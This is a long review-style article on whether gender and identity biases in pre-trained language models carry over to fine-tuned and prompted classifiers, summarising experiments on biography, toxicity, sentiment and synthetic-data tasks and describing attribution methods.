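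The share of "she/her" biographies within each occupation in the fine-tuning data had a coefficient, β₂, of 0.633. An occupation with 10 percentage points more "she/her" biographies therefore had a TPR ratio 6.5% higher (a factor of e^0.0633). The coefficient for upstream bias was −0.018. Reducing upstream bias by 0.3, as debiasing did for nurses, was associated with a rise of only 0.5% in the ratio, whereas the hypothesis predicts a fall. In the unmodified model, upstream bias alone explained 3% of the variation in the ratio. Adding the share of "she/her" biographies raised this to 50%.

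For the comments, the corresponding variable was the proportion of each identity term's mentions that were toxic. A 10-percentage-point increase in this proportion was associated with a 6.3% higher false-positive rate, and a one-standard-deviation increase in upstream negativity was associated with a 3.7% higher rate.

The researchers conclude that the task data account for most of the link between upstream and downstream bias. Their figures support this for the biographies, but less so for the toxic comments, where upstream bias may have an influence of its own. If toxic mentions in the task data had produced the correlation, controlling for them should have shrunk the coefficient for upstream bias. In the unmodified model, the coefficient instead rose slightly, from 0.569 without the control to 0.591 with the full set of controls. With an alternative measure of upstream bias, it fell from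 0.399 to about 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Why balancing the task data changed so little

Balancing the task data by gender barely changed the downstream biases in an experiment by Steed and colleagues. They discarded biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had as many "she/her" biographies as "he/him" ones, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest. The resulting biases had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. In the two-number example from the previous section, balanced data forced the weight on gender to zero, so the real case must differ from that example in some way.

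One possibility is that male and female surgeons write about different specialties, a difference that would remain after discarding some of the men's biographies. Another is that the bias comes from pre-training. Gender and occupation may overlap in the pre-trained representations, and a few passes through balanced data may not teach the classifier to cancel the overlap.

The comments provide a clearer test, because the researchers also removed every mention of the identity terms from the task data, both with and without pre-training. The table gives the correlation with the biases of the ordinary classifier:

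| | Identity terms present in task data | All mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained RoBERTa | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The bias disappeared only when the researchers used a model without pre-training and also removed "gay" from the fine-tuning data. A pre-trained model that never saw the word during fine-tuning still treated it much as before, and RoBERTa classified a text containing only that word as toxic. A model that started with random weights developed the same biases after only a few mentions in the fine-tuning data.

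Either source was therefore enough to produce much of the pattern. When either of two causes can produce a bias alone, removing one changes little, so that cause looks unimportant. The results with random weights show that the biographies can create the gaps without pre-training, but pre-training might still cause bias if the biographies were free of it.

The biography results lack a comparison with a model that started from random weights and was fine-tuned on balanced data. If balancing removed that model's gaps, pre-training would probably explain why balancing failed for RoBERTa. If the gaps remained, the cause would probably be differences between the men's and women's texts.

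Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, came closer to an answer by repeating much of the study with BERT. Balancing the pronouns again had little effect. They then searched BERT's representations for the words most similar to "he" and "she", checked by hand that they were related to gender, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the bias for every occupation in the pre-trained model and almost eliminated it in the model with random weights.

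Much of the gap thus seems to depend on gendered words rather than on specialties. Deletion worked where balancing failed, as we would expect if the representations overlap, because deletion removes the words that would trigger the overlap. But the overlap is still a conjecture, and the near-absence of bias with random weights is also consistent with the classifier having learned what those words imply from the task data.

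### When the task data leave a bias untouched

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain mathematically why a bias can survive when the task data do not contain the feature involved. Suppose a linear classifier starts fine-tuning with weights w from an earlier task. For an example x with label y, training changes the weights by a multiple of

(σ(w · x) − y) × x

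where σ converts a score into a probability. Every change is therefore a multiple of some training example. If a direction v is perpendicular to all the examples, so that v · x = 0 for each of them, then w · v never changes.

For instance, suppose a classifier starts with a weight of 0.8 on a gender feature, and that feature is zero for every text in the new task because none of them mentions gender. The weight stays at 0.8 however long fine-tuning runs, and it affects the result for any later text that does mention gender. Directions that fine-tuning leaves unchanged must exist whenever there are fewer training examples than dimensions.

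Salman and colleagues tested whether bias survives fine-tuning in image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and pre-trained a network on the altered collection. They then adapted the network to new tasks whose pictures had no squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused many errors. The effect was strongest when they trained only the last layer, but it persisted when they fine-tuned the whole network. Its strength after fine-tuning did not depend on how many of the original pictures had contained a square.

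More natural features gave similar results. One network had learned to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which people appeared only with dogs. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, it was still highly sensitive to their presence. ImageNet models that the researchers had not manipulated associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. After fine-tuning on ten unrelated categories, they were still sensitive to such shapes, while networks trained only on those categories were not.

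The researchers also tried to counteract the yellow square by adding it at random to all classes of the new task. This removed the bias when they fine-tuned all layers, but not completely when they trained only the last one. In another experiment, they first trained a network on faces in which most men were old and most women young. They then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of young and old men and women, but the network still tended to label men as old.

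This evidence comes from images, and a planted yellow square is much simpler than a stereotype. But the comments without identity terms are a close equivalent in text, and the bias survived there too because nothing in the task data could correct it.

#### Gender in film reviews

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, looked for a similar effect in sentiment classifiers. They fine-tuned seven models from the BERT family on film reviews from the website IMDb. Then they made a male and a female version of each test review by changing words such as "he" and "actress", and measured bias as

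Bias = average of [sentiment(male version) − sentiment(female version)]

where sentiment runs from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). They used three lists of gendered words, with 5, 17 and 341 pairs. For each list, they trained the models on the original reviews, on reviews without the listed words, and on a balanced set with a male and a female version of every review. This made 63 classifiers, of which 57 had a significant bias. In 41 cases the male versions received higher scores, and in 16 the female ones did.

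Removing or balancing the words did not change the size of the biases much, but changing the pre-trained model did. DistilBERT's biases were about half as large as those of BERT and RoBERTa, while those of ALBERT, a version of BERT with far fewer parameters, were about twice as large. Within each family, larger models had larger biases. The researchers therefore think the biases come from pre-training.

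The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The average absolute difference per review, which prevents opposite preferences from cancelling out, is between 0.0016 and 0.0172 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences this small are statistically significant mainly because there were so many test reviews. Balancing also seems to have reduced the bias. All the classifiers that the researchers list as having no significant difference were trained on balanced reviews. With the list of 17 pairs, balancing reduced the overall preference for male versions from 0.0025 to 0.0004 in the large RoBERTa model, and from 0.0130 to −0.0009 in the large ALBERT model. The seven models differ in architecture and size but learned from similar text, so comparing them reveals little about the influence of the corpus.

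### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

If a reduction in bias carries over through fine-tuning, one developer could reduce a model's bias once, and everyone who fine-tuned it would benefit. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tried this with RoBERTa in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned the model on one labelled dataset while reducing bias, then discarded the output layer and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without taking further steps to reduce bias.

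For hate speech, they reduced bias by penalising the model for relying on words such as "Muslim" or "black":

Loss = classification error + α × Σ (importance of each group word)²

A word's importance is how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. The two datasets came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and were used in both orders.

In the table, "group differences" is the sum of the gaps between each group's false-positive rate and the overall rate, measured on artificial test sentences. "News accuracy" is the percentage the classifier did not flag among harmless *New York Times* sentences that mention a group.

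| Training | Gab: group differences | Gab: news accuracy | Stormfront: group differences | Stormfront: news accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the task | 20.0 | 72.1 | 11.5 | 73.1 |
| Other dataset first, no mitigation | 14.0 | 66.7 | 8.3 | 77.0 |
| Other dataset first, with mitigation | 12.2 | 75.3 | 6.9 | 81.2 |
| Mitigation on the task itself | 4.2 | 81.2 | 3.8 | 83.7 |

Bias was lower after mitigation on the other dataset than after direct fine-tuning. But most of the fall in group differences also occurred without mitigation, because the model had trained on more hate speech data. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, and only one of its four differences (Stormfront news accuracy) clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The effect was clearer when each stage used half of the Gab data, where mitigation in the first stage lowered the group differences after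 the second stage from 17.7 to 10.0.

Other combinations gave mixed results. Mitigation on one set of tweets made a classifier trained on another set less likely to flag African American English as harmful. In coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), training on biographies first increased the bias, and mitigation only partly offset the increase. The difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points with direct fine-tuning, 10.5 after training on the biographies and 9.3 after training on them with mitigation. Attempts to reduce several biases in one model were unstable.

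Jin and colleagues also examined why the effect lasts. In the mitigated model, group words had little importance, and the gradient of that importance was also small, so the first steps of fine-tuning were unlikely to change it much. Freezing the model made the bias worse in two of three cases, although it might be expected to preserve the benefit better. The researchers suggest that a frozen model is less flexible and therefore more likely to rely on simple cues.

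These results support a fairly specific kind of transfer. A model that has learned not to treat "Muslim" as a sign of hate speech in one dataset can partly retain this in another. Reducing bias on the task itself still usually worked much better.

### The pre-training corpus and the size of the model

Unlike these studies, *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (Ali, Panda and colleagues, 2024) varied the pre-training text while keeping the architecture the same. The researchers pre-trained BERT in four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, Common Crawl text, or both.

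The pre-trained models' bias reflected the text they were trained on. Models trained on Common Crawl completed sentences about identity groups more negatively than those trained on Wikipedia, and the Common Crawl text was also more negative about most of the groups. Larger models showed slightly more gender stereotyping when trained on Wikipedia, and seemed to show less when trained on Common Crawl. Word counts partly fit this pattern. For example, "professor" appeared with male pronouns significantly more often in Wikipedia, while "teacher" appeared more with male pronouns in Wikipedia and more with female pronouns in Common Crawl.

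After fine-tuning on toxicity, however, larger models had a lower median false-positive rate and smaller differences between groups, regardless of the corpus. A larger model can thus have more upstream bias than a smaller one and still make a less biased classifier. This may be partly arithmetical, because a more accurate classifier produces fewer false positives for any group.

"Gay", "queer" and "homosexual" remained outliers at every size and with every corpus. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, following Steed's results. But they created that data by inserting the identity terms into toxic and non-toxic sentence templates. If every term filled the same templates, the fine-tuning data did not distinguish "gay" from the other terms, and pre-training would be the more likely source. The researchers also stopped pre-training after 8,000 steps, so the models were far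 from fully trained.

### Why the studies disagree

The most useful evidence comes from *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which tested the same altered models on several tasks. The researchers changed the pre-training of the large BERT model in two ways. For one model, they continued pre-training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so weakens associations between words. For another, they pre-trained from scratch on Wikipedia plus a copy of each gendered sentence with the gendered words swapped, such as "man" for "woman".

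In the coreference task, bias was the correlation between the model's tendency to link "she" to a profession and that profession's share of women. In the similarity task, the model rated how similar a sentence such as "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". Bias was the correlation between the difference in the two ratings and the profession's share of women. For the biographies, bias was the slope of the true-positive-rate gap against the profession's share of women.

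| Task | Original BERT | More dropout | Swapped sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Upstream bias appeared to transfer when tested on sentence similarity but not when tested on biographies, so a study using only one of these tasks would have reached a conclusion that depended on its choice. ALBERT showed the same contrast.

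The amount and content of the labelled data can explain much of this. Hundreds of thousands of biographies link gendered language to occupations, so during fine-tuning a model can learn any of these associations that pre-training left out. The similarity dataset is much smaller and is not about who does which job. Bias still rose during fine-tuning on it, but stayed lower in the altered models. For coreference, Webster and colleagues kept BERT frozen, so the task data could not change its representations.

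*From Global to Local* (2025), which studies bias transfer in the image-and-text model CLIP, describes a similar pattern in earlier research on images, in which pre-training can affect a fine-tuned vision model's bias only if the fine-tuning data are scarce or biased themselves.

What counts as bias also differs between tasks. Webster and colleagues point out that a model with no concept of gender would score zero for bias on coreference and sentence similarity, but might not on the biographies, because the texts about men and women differ in other ways. They also warn of labelling errors in the biographies.

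If upstream and downstream measures capture different things, a low correlation between them is weak evidence that bias does not transfer. Steed and colleagues measured how RoBERTa associated pronouns with job titles, then tested the fine-tuned classifier on biographies with the pronouns removed. The classifier had to rely on other words, such as "mother", whose associations might be different. Steed and colleagues chose their upstream measure partly because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found in 2021 that upstream and downstream measures do not reliably correlate for static word vectors.

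The interventions also changed different parts of the model. SentDebias and added noise altered RoBERTa's embeddings, whereas Jin and Webster retrained the whole network. Debiasing the embeddings may have made so little difference because associations survived in later layers, but that can't explain the result with random weights.

The experiments are evidence against both forms of the hypothesis as general rules. The biographies are the clearest counterexample, since models showed nearly the same gaps on them without pre-training. But inherited associations can matter a great deal when the labelled data are few, leave out the relevant words, or can't change the model's representations.

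### Tests on newer models

The experiments above date from 2020 to 2024. Those on text used encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa, with at most a few hundred million parameters. Such models are still common in text classification, but the results may not hold for generative models with billions of parameters.

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 with questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Their training method lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer, raises that of the other answer and penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities. Another term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts. The researchers then built classifiers for credit, employment and income, either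 by fine-tuning the models or by using them to extract features.

Classifiers were fairer in most settings when the upstream bias was reduced, without a significant loss of accuracy. The researchers selected the classifiers for accuracy alone, so the improvement did not come from picking the fairest ones. Reducing the bias directly gives better evidence for transfer in large models than a correlation would. However, the questions were closely related to the later tasks, as in the hate speech experiments by Jin and colleagues. The classifiers also took tables of personal and financial data as input, which contain far fewer proxy words than a biography.

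Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared how pre-training and fine-tuning affect bias by swapping two models' fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. Across 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed, models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

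This design is a good way to test the bias transfer hypothesis, but nobody seems to have applied it to occupation or toxicity classifiers on this scale. The results may not carry over to occupation classifiers, because instruction data cover many topics and may not change most inherited biases, whereas thousands of labelled biographies bear directly on one. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so their pre-training text may not fully explain why their results differ.

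Whether an internal measure of bias can predict a newer model's behaviour seems to depend partly on how the model was fine-tuned. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) compares shifts in the representations of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with their scores on a separate bias test. The two were significantly related in all three families when fine-tuning had changed all the weights. The relationship was noisier with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, and it was absent for Gemma (r = −0.04). Both measurements were taken after fine-tuning, so they can't be used to determine how much of the bias came from pre-training.

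Prompting involves no fine-tuning, so labelled examples can't overwrite what the model has learned. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.94 between the gender bias of pre-trained models and their bias when prompted to resolve pronouns.

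## What happens when a prompted language model classifies, or writes the training data?

To classify text by prompting, a developer describes the task, perhaps adds a few labelled examples, and takes the next word the model produces as the label. Prompting does not change the model's parameters, so a prompted model that uses gender to predict a person's occupation must have learned to do so in its earlier training or from the examples in the prompt.

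The labels also work differently in a prompted model. In a fine-tuned classifier, "nurse" is only a numbered output, and the labelled data determine what goes with it. A prompted model answers with the word "nurse", which it has seen many times in pre-training. Prompting can work without any examples because the model already connects nurses with wards and patients, but it learned those connections from the same text that connects nurses with "she".

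Prompted models show the familiar pattern on the Bias in Bios biographies. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports that their true-positive rate is higher when the gender suggested by a person's first name fits the stereotype of their occupation. The models were given no labelled biographies, so they can't have learned this from task data, although their pre-training text may include some of the same web pages. Asking for fairness seems to help little. In the tests of Llama 3.1 in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, the root mean square of the gaps was 28.5 without a countermeasure, 28.9 with a debiasing prefix and 25.9 with self-debiasing.

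### Bias before and after prompting

The strongest evidence against the bias transfer hypothesis came from fine-tuned models. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, tested the hypothesis by prompting Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They used all 3,160 WinoBias sentences. The pronoun could refer to either of the two occupations in half of the sentences, and to only one in the other half.

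The researchers asked each model about the same sentences in different ways. In the "intrinsic" test, the model simply continued the text with an occupation. In the prompted tests, it answered a multiple-choice question whose options were the two occupations and "Unknown", either with no examples or after three. For each occupation, they computed

Selection bias = rate of choosing it with a male pronoun − rate of choosing it with a female pronoun

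The table shows the average size of this difference over all occupations, in percentage points:

| Model and sentences | Continuing the text | Question, no examples | Question, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ambiguous | 46.0 | 48.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, unambiguous | 27.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Falcon 40B, ambiguous | 39.7 | 45.4 | 38.8 |
| Falcon 40B, unambiguous | 19.2 | 11.0 | 15.4 |
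| Llama 3 70B, ambiguous | 38.4 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, unambiguous | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Mistral is missing from the table because the paper gives it exactly the same zero-example figures as Llama 3 8B, presumably by mistake.

In every model, the biases for each occupation before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or more, so prompting preserved the pattern of bias across occupations, though not always its size. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias over ambiguous sentences and unambiguous ones, where the meaning gives the answer, fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points. The two smaller models improved on the unambiguous sentences but hardly at all on the ambiguous ones.

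This figure is not comparable with the correlation of 0.43 that Steed and colleagues found on the biographies. Mackraz and colleagues deliberately used one measure throughout and compared a model with itself, on the same sentences and with the same parameters, which makes a high correlation much less surprising. The correlation shows that turning the task into a question does not reorder the associations. That is a narrower result than showing that they transfer to a new task, such as classifying biographies.

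The models had also been through instruction tuning, so the "before" measurement did not isolate pre-training. *Bias after Prompting*, a follow-up by the same team, tested versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The intrinsic biases of the tuned and untuned versions correlated at 0.98 or more. In these two models, at least, the pattern existed before instruction tuning. On a question-answering test about other groups, the correlations were weaker for nationality (at least 0.42) and sexual orientation (at least 0.47).

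#### Can the prompt remove the bias?

Asking Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality lowered its average bias only from 27.8 to 25.8 points, while asking it to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8. Giving the model 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes, concentrated on the occupations with the largest biases, lowered the average to 15.1, but the correlation with the intrinsic biases was still at least 0.90.

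The team reversed the pattern only by beginning the prompt with the opposite of a stereotype, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The correlation became −0.62 in Llama 3 8B and −0.80 in the 70B model, but stayed at 0.87 in Falcon. Irrelevant statements, such as that all people are alive, had no such effect. The reversal left Llama 3 8B biased in the opposite direction, as it was right on 95% of unambiguous sentences that went against the stereotype and 80% of those that fitted it. Replacing "all" with "most" brought the two figures within about a point of each other and lowered the average bias to 9.3.

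### Stereotyped objects in the background

The questions in WinoBias are about the pronoun and the occupations. A biography also mentions spouses, patients, employers and hobbies, and these may affect a prompted model's output even when they reveal nothing about the person described. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this directly in *Guilt by Association*.

The researchers started from a known effect, semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the answer. Told that a man likes yellow, a model may say that he drives a school bus. To test whether models do this because they are too eager to infer what the man is like, the researchers compared two kinds of prompt. Both said that Henry likes koalas, but one asked for Henry's favourite food and the other asked about Michael. They checked how often the answer was closer in meaning to "koalas" than the answer the model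 gave without the sentence about koalas. Chance is 50%, and all nine models stayed well above it even when the question was about Michael. Four of them leaked more in that case than when the question was about Henry.

For gender, they collected 124 stereotyped concepts, including shops, sports, occupations and academic subjects. They labelled each one as female or male, and GloVe word vectors agreed with every label. Each concept appeared in two kinds of sentence, and each kind had its own control:

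| Condition | Sentence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Someone shopped at a cosmetics store. | Someone shopped at some store. |
| Indirect | Someone walked past a cosmetics store. | Someone was walking down the street. |

The model then had to state the person's likely gender by completing a sentence or answering a question. Four wordings per condition and 21 neutral concepts for comparison brought the total to 1,160 prompts. The researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt in both formats.

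Shopping at a cosmetics store (the direct condition) is some evidence of a person's gender, whereas walking past one (the indirect condition) is almost none. Yet in the indirect condition, female-associated concepts raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large in the indirect condition as in the direct one.

The sampled answers could in principle reflect how the researchers drew or classified them, so they also examined the probabilities of the next word after the first sentence. They calculated

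Shift = log [P(female words) / P(male words)] with the concept − the same quantity for the control

and reversed the sign for male-associated concepts. The average was 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, or 81% as much. A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped gender. It went in the expected direction for 119 of the 124 concepts.

The controls don't match perfectly, since "was walking down the street" differs from "walked past" in more than the mention of the shop. Neutral concepts also moved the models slightly towards female words in the indirect condition, by 0.11 to 0.23. This shift cancels out in the combined average. It may inflate the figures for female-associated concepts, but it is too small to explain them, since they range from 0.81 to 1.02. The effect of male-associated concepts was smaller and varied more, from 0.08 in Qwen to 0.55 in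 Mistral.

The nine models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The word probabilities come only from the four base models. None of the nine is among the strongest models of late 2026. The prompts were in English and limited to two genders, and Chen and colleagues kept them short because a long text contains many other cues that could cause a shift.

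They also tested whether mentioning an object affects the predicted gender, whereas in an occupation classifier a gendered word would have to affect the predicted job. If leakage works in that direction too, a physician's biography that mentions "women" only as patients could still shift the prediction towards occupations associated with women. De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent network gave weight to the same word, but a large language model might have been expected to work out whom the word describes.

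### The meaning of the label words

Labelled examples in a prompt add a second source of information, which can conflict with what the label words mean. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, created this conflict by swapping the labels in the examples, so that favourable film reviews were marked NEG and unfavourable ones POS. He tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics.

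On short film reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the true labels 90.4% of the time without examples and 92.5% with eight correctly labelled ones. When the examples had swapped labels, this accuracy fell only slightly after one example, to 86.6%, then to 68.6% after four and 47.4% after eight. A model that followed the swapped labels perfectly would score zero, so after eight examples Llama was following them about half the time.

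Krishna Kumar concludes that examples cannot override label meanings in models of this size. His main evidence is an "override rate" of zero in every test. But this rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the swapped one, which always differ, so even a model that reversed the labels perfectly would score zero. The accuracies support a weaker claim that eight swapped examples are not enough to reverse the labels completely. With eight examples, accuracy on the film reviews ranged from 37.4% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 81.6% in Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy did not clearly depend on model size, as Gemma's 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions scored 66.9% and 63.0%.

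#### Separating the examples from the meaning

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, examined how models combine the two. They first used meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that the answer could come only from the examples. They changed one sentence or label in a prompt, transferred internal values from the changed prompt to the original, and observed how far the answer moved. In Qwen3-4B, the computation has two main steps:

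1. In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) copy the class of each example sentence to the position of its label.
2. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels that match.

In few-shot classification of this kind, the model therefore looks up a class that it must already represent. When a class could not be read linearly from the model's representations, such as one based on the third letter of a word, no number of examples made it usable. This link between linear readability and usability is correlational, but it resembles Mehri and Schütze's finding that fine-tuning builds on information that is already linearly readable.

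The researchers then used meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", once correctly and once swapped. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the examples support minus that of the other label. If R is the influence of the examples and P that of the words' meaning, then

margin with natural labels = R + P

margin with swapped labels = R − P

so half the sum of the two margins gives R, and half the difference gives P. The results for four sizes of Qwen3 base models were:

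| Parameters | Natural labels | Swapped labels | Examples (R) | Meaning (P) | P/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |

When the labels are swapped, the two influences cancel in the smallest model, while the largest model follows the examples with odds of almost three to one. Larger models are not freer of what they inherited, because the influence of meaning more than doubled over this range, but the influence of the examples grew faster. Instruction tuning did not shift the balance towards the examples. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it multiplied both influences by about 2.5, and the ratio between them went from 0.88 to 0.92.

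This suggests that a larger model will be easier to correct with examples, but without examples it may apply its inherited associations at least as strongly as a smaller one. Gao and Gao did not study stereotypes, though, and P includes everything a label word means, and a classifier needs most of that meaning. They also tested only two classes at a time, on short sentences, using models of up to 8 billion parameters.

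#### When the examples limit the answers

Examples in a prompt can also override the meaning of the text being classified. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on descriptions of dogs that followed eight examples with the same label, such as "cat". Accuracy on the dogs was at most 12%. When the examples were instead labelled with a mixture of five nonsense words, models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

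This is compatible with the other results if the examples largely determine which words a model considers as answers, and the meanings of those words influence which one it chooses. In a task with 28 occupations, this implies a different kind of error, where a base model might rarely answer "surgeon" for anyone if the examples in the prompt happen to include no surgeons. A chat format reduced the effect in one instruction-tuned Llama model but did not remove it.

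### Classifiers trained on model-written text

A language model's associations can also reach a classifier that is not built on it. Developers who lack labelled examples can have a language model write them, then train a smaller classifier on them. The associations are then in the training data itself, so even a bag-of-words classifier with no pre-training could inherit them. They should be easier to find there than in a model's parameters, because anyone with the dataset can count how often each word appears with each label.

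Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, did such a count. In SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which Gardner and colleagues found many suspect words, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that is false. Proebsting and Poliak gave the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B for a third of the training captions. They then used PMI to find the words most associated with each gender. These are some of them:

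| Writer | With "woman" or "women" | With "man" or "men" |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | mascara, knits, yoga, cakes | wrestling, poker, suits, cars |
| GPT-4 | ballgown, oven, baking, shopping | mowing, suit, football, skyscraper |
| Llama 2 | makeup, knitting, sunbathing, tea | beard, golf, football |
| Mistral | cradling, sewing, baby, groceries | boxing, sparring, fighting, horse |

The models' lists are about as stereotyped as the crowd workers'. Exceptions include an association between "woman" and "scientist" in some of the sentences by Llama 2 and Mistral. The lists include words that occurred with a gender word as few as three times, so some entries may be due to chance. The human-written captions may also account for part of the pattern, although the researchers left out words that already appeared in the caption.

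The models did much worse than the crowd workers at avoiding words that reveal the label. In GPT-4's sentences, "swimming" appeared 16,281 times, and 92% of those sentences were false. GPT-4 evidently often contradicted a caption by saying that the people were swimming, which works for almost any caption. The most frequent word of this kind in the crowd workers' sentences, "sleeping", appeared only 1,747 times.

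To measure how much such words reveal, the researchers trained classifiers that never saw the caption, so they should have been right only about a third of the time. A fine-tuned BERT reached 72% on the human-written sentences and 86% to 96% on the model-written ones. A simple classifier with only ten words as input exceeded 60% on every model's data but barely beat guessing on the human data. These tests show that a classifier could succeed by relying on single words, but not that one with access to the caption would do so. The researchers used a single prompt and did not filter the output, though many developers would.

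Model-written text can also help counter misleading word associations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) looks for two-word phrases that predict the label, then has a language model minimally edit the first sentence of a pair so that a different label becomes correct. The same phrase then appears with conflicting labels and no longer predicts the answer. This works only for phrases that someone has already identified.

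#### From the text to the classifier's decisions

Gender associations in model-written training text can bias a classifier. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to recognise six professions from a mixture of real biographies and biographies the model had written. They varied the model-written share from 5% to 50%, and at every share accuracy rose for men and fell for women. However, they had designed most of their prompts to put biases into the text, so the experiment does not show how much bias a model adds without being asked to.

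In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 real biographies, with equal numbers from each profession. In each of five rounds, they had the model write new biographies, without asking for biased ones, and then trained it on them. After each round, the model had to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician, for real biographies it had not seen.

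When the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, an aggregate measure of the true-positive-rate gaps rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round and to 19.4 by the fifth. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed in the first round, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the early increase.

When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones, the gap measure rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. This later drop was hardly an improvement in fairness, because accuracy on the professions had also fallen, from 80% to 72%, and the MMLU score had dropped to about chance.

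## Can word-level explanations reveal a shortcut?

An attribution method scores each word in a text by how much it contributed to the classifier's prediction. Someone who suspects that an occupation classifier relies on "her" can check that word's score in any one biography. The scores depend on the trained classifier and not just on its labelled data, so they can in principle pick up an association that came from pre-training.

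The methods define a word's contribution differently and often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which four methods scored the words in a film review for their contribution to a BERT sentiment classifier's prediction. One method scored the name "eastwood" highest, two scored it lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer could not have told from these scores whether the classifier linked particular names to good or bad reviews.

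### How the methods score a word

In the formulas below, f(x) is the classifier's score for one label, such as "nurse", and xᵢ is the vector for the i-th word.

The simplest methods use the gradient ∇ᵢf(x), which describes how the score would respond to a small change in the word's vector. The gradient has as many numbers as the vector, so one has to reduce it to a single score. One option is its length (the L2 norm), which is never negative and therefore doesn't show whether the word counts for or against the label. Gradient times input keeps the sign:

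sᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Both versions can miss an important word if the classifier's score has levelled off, because a small change then makes no difference. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline b that contains no information, such as vectors of zeros or a text made of mask tokens. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real text:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(b + t(x − b)) dt

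In practice, software approximates the integral with 100 or 1,000 steps. The scores of all the words add up to f(x) − f(b).

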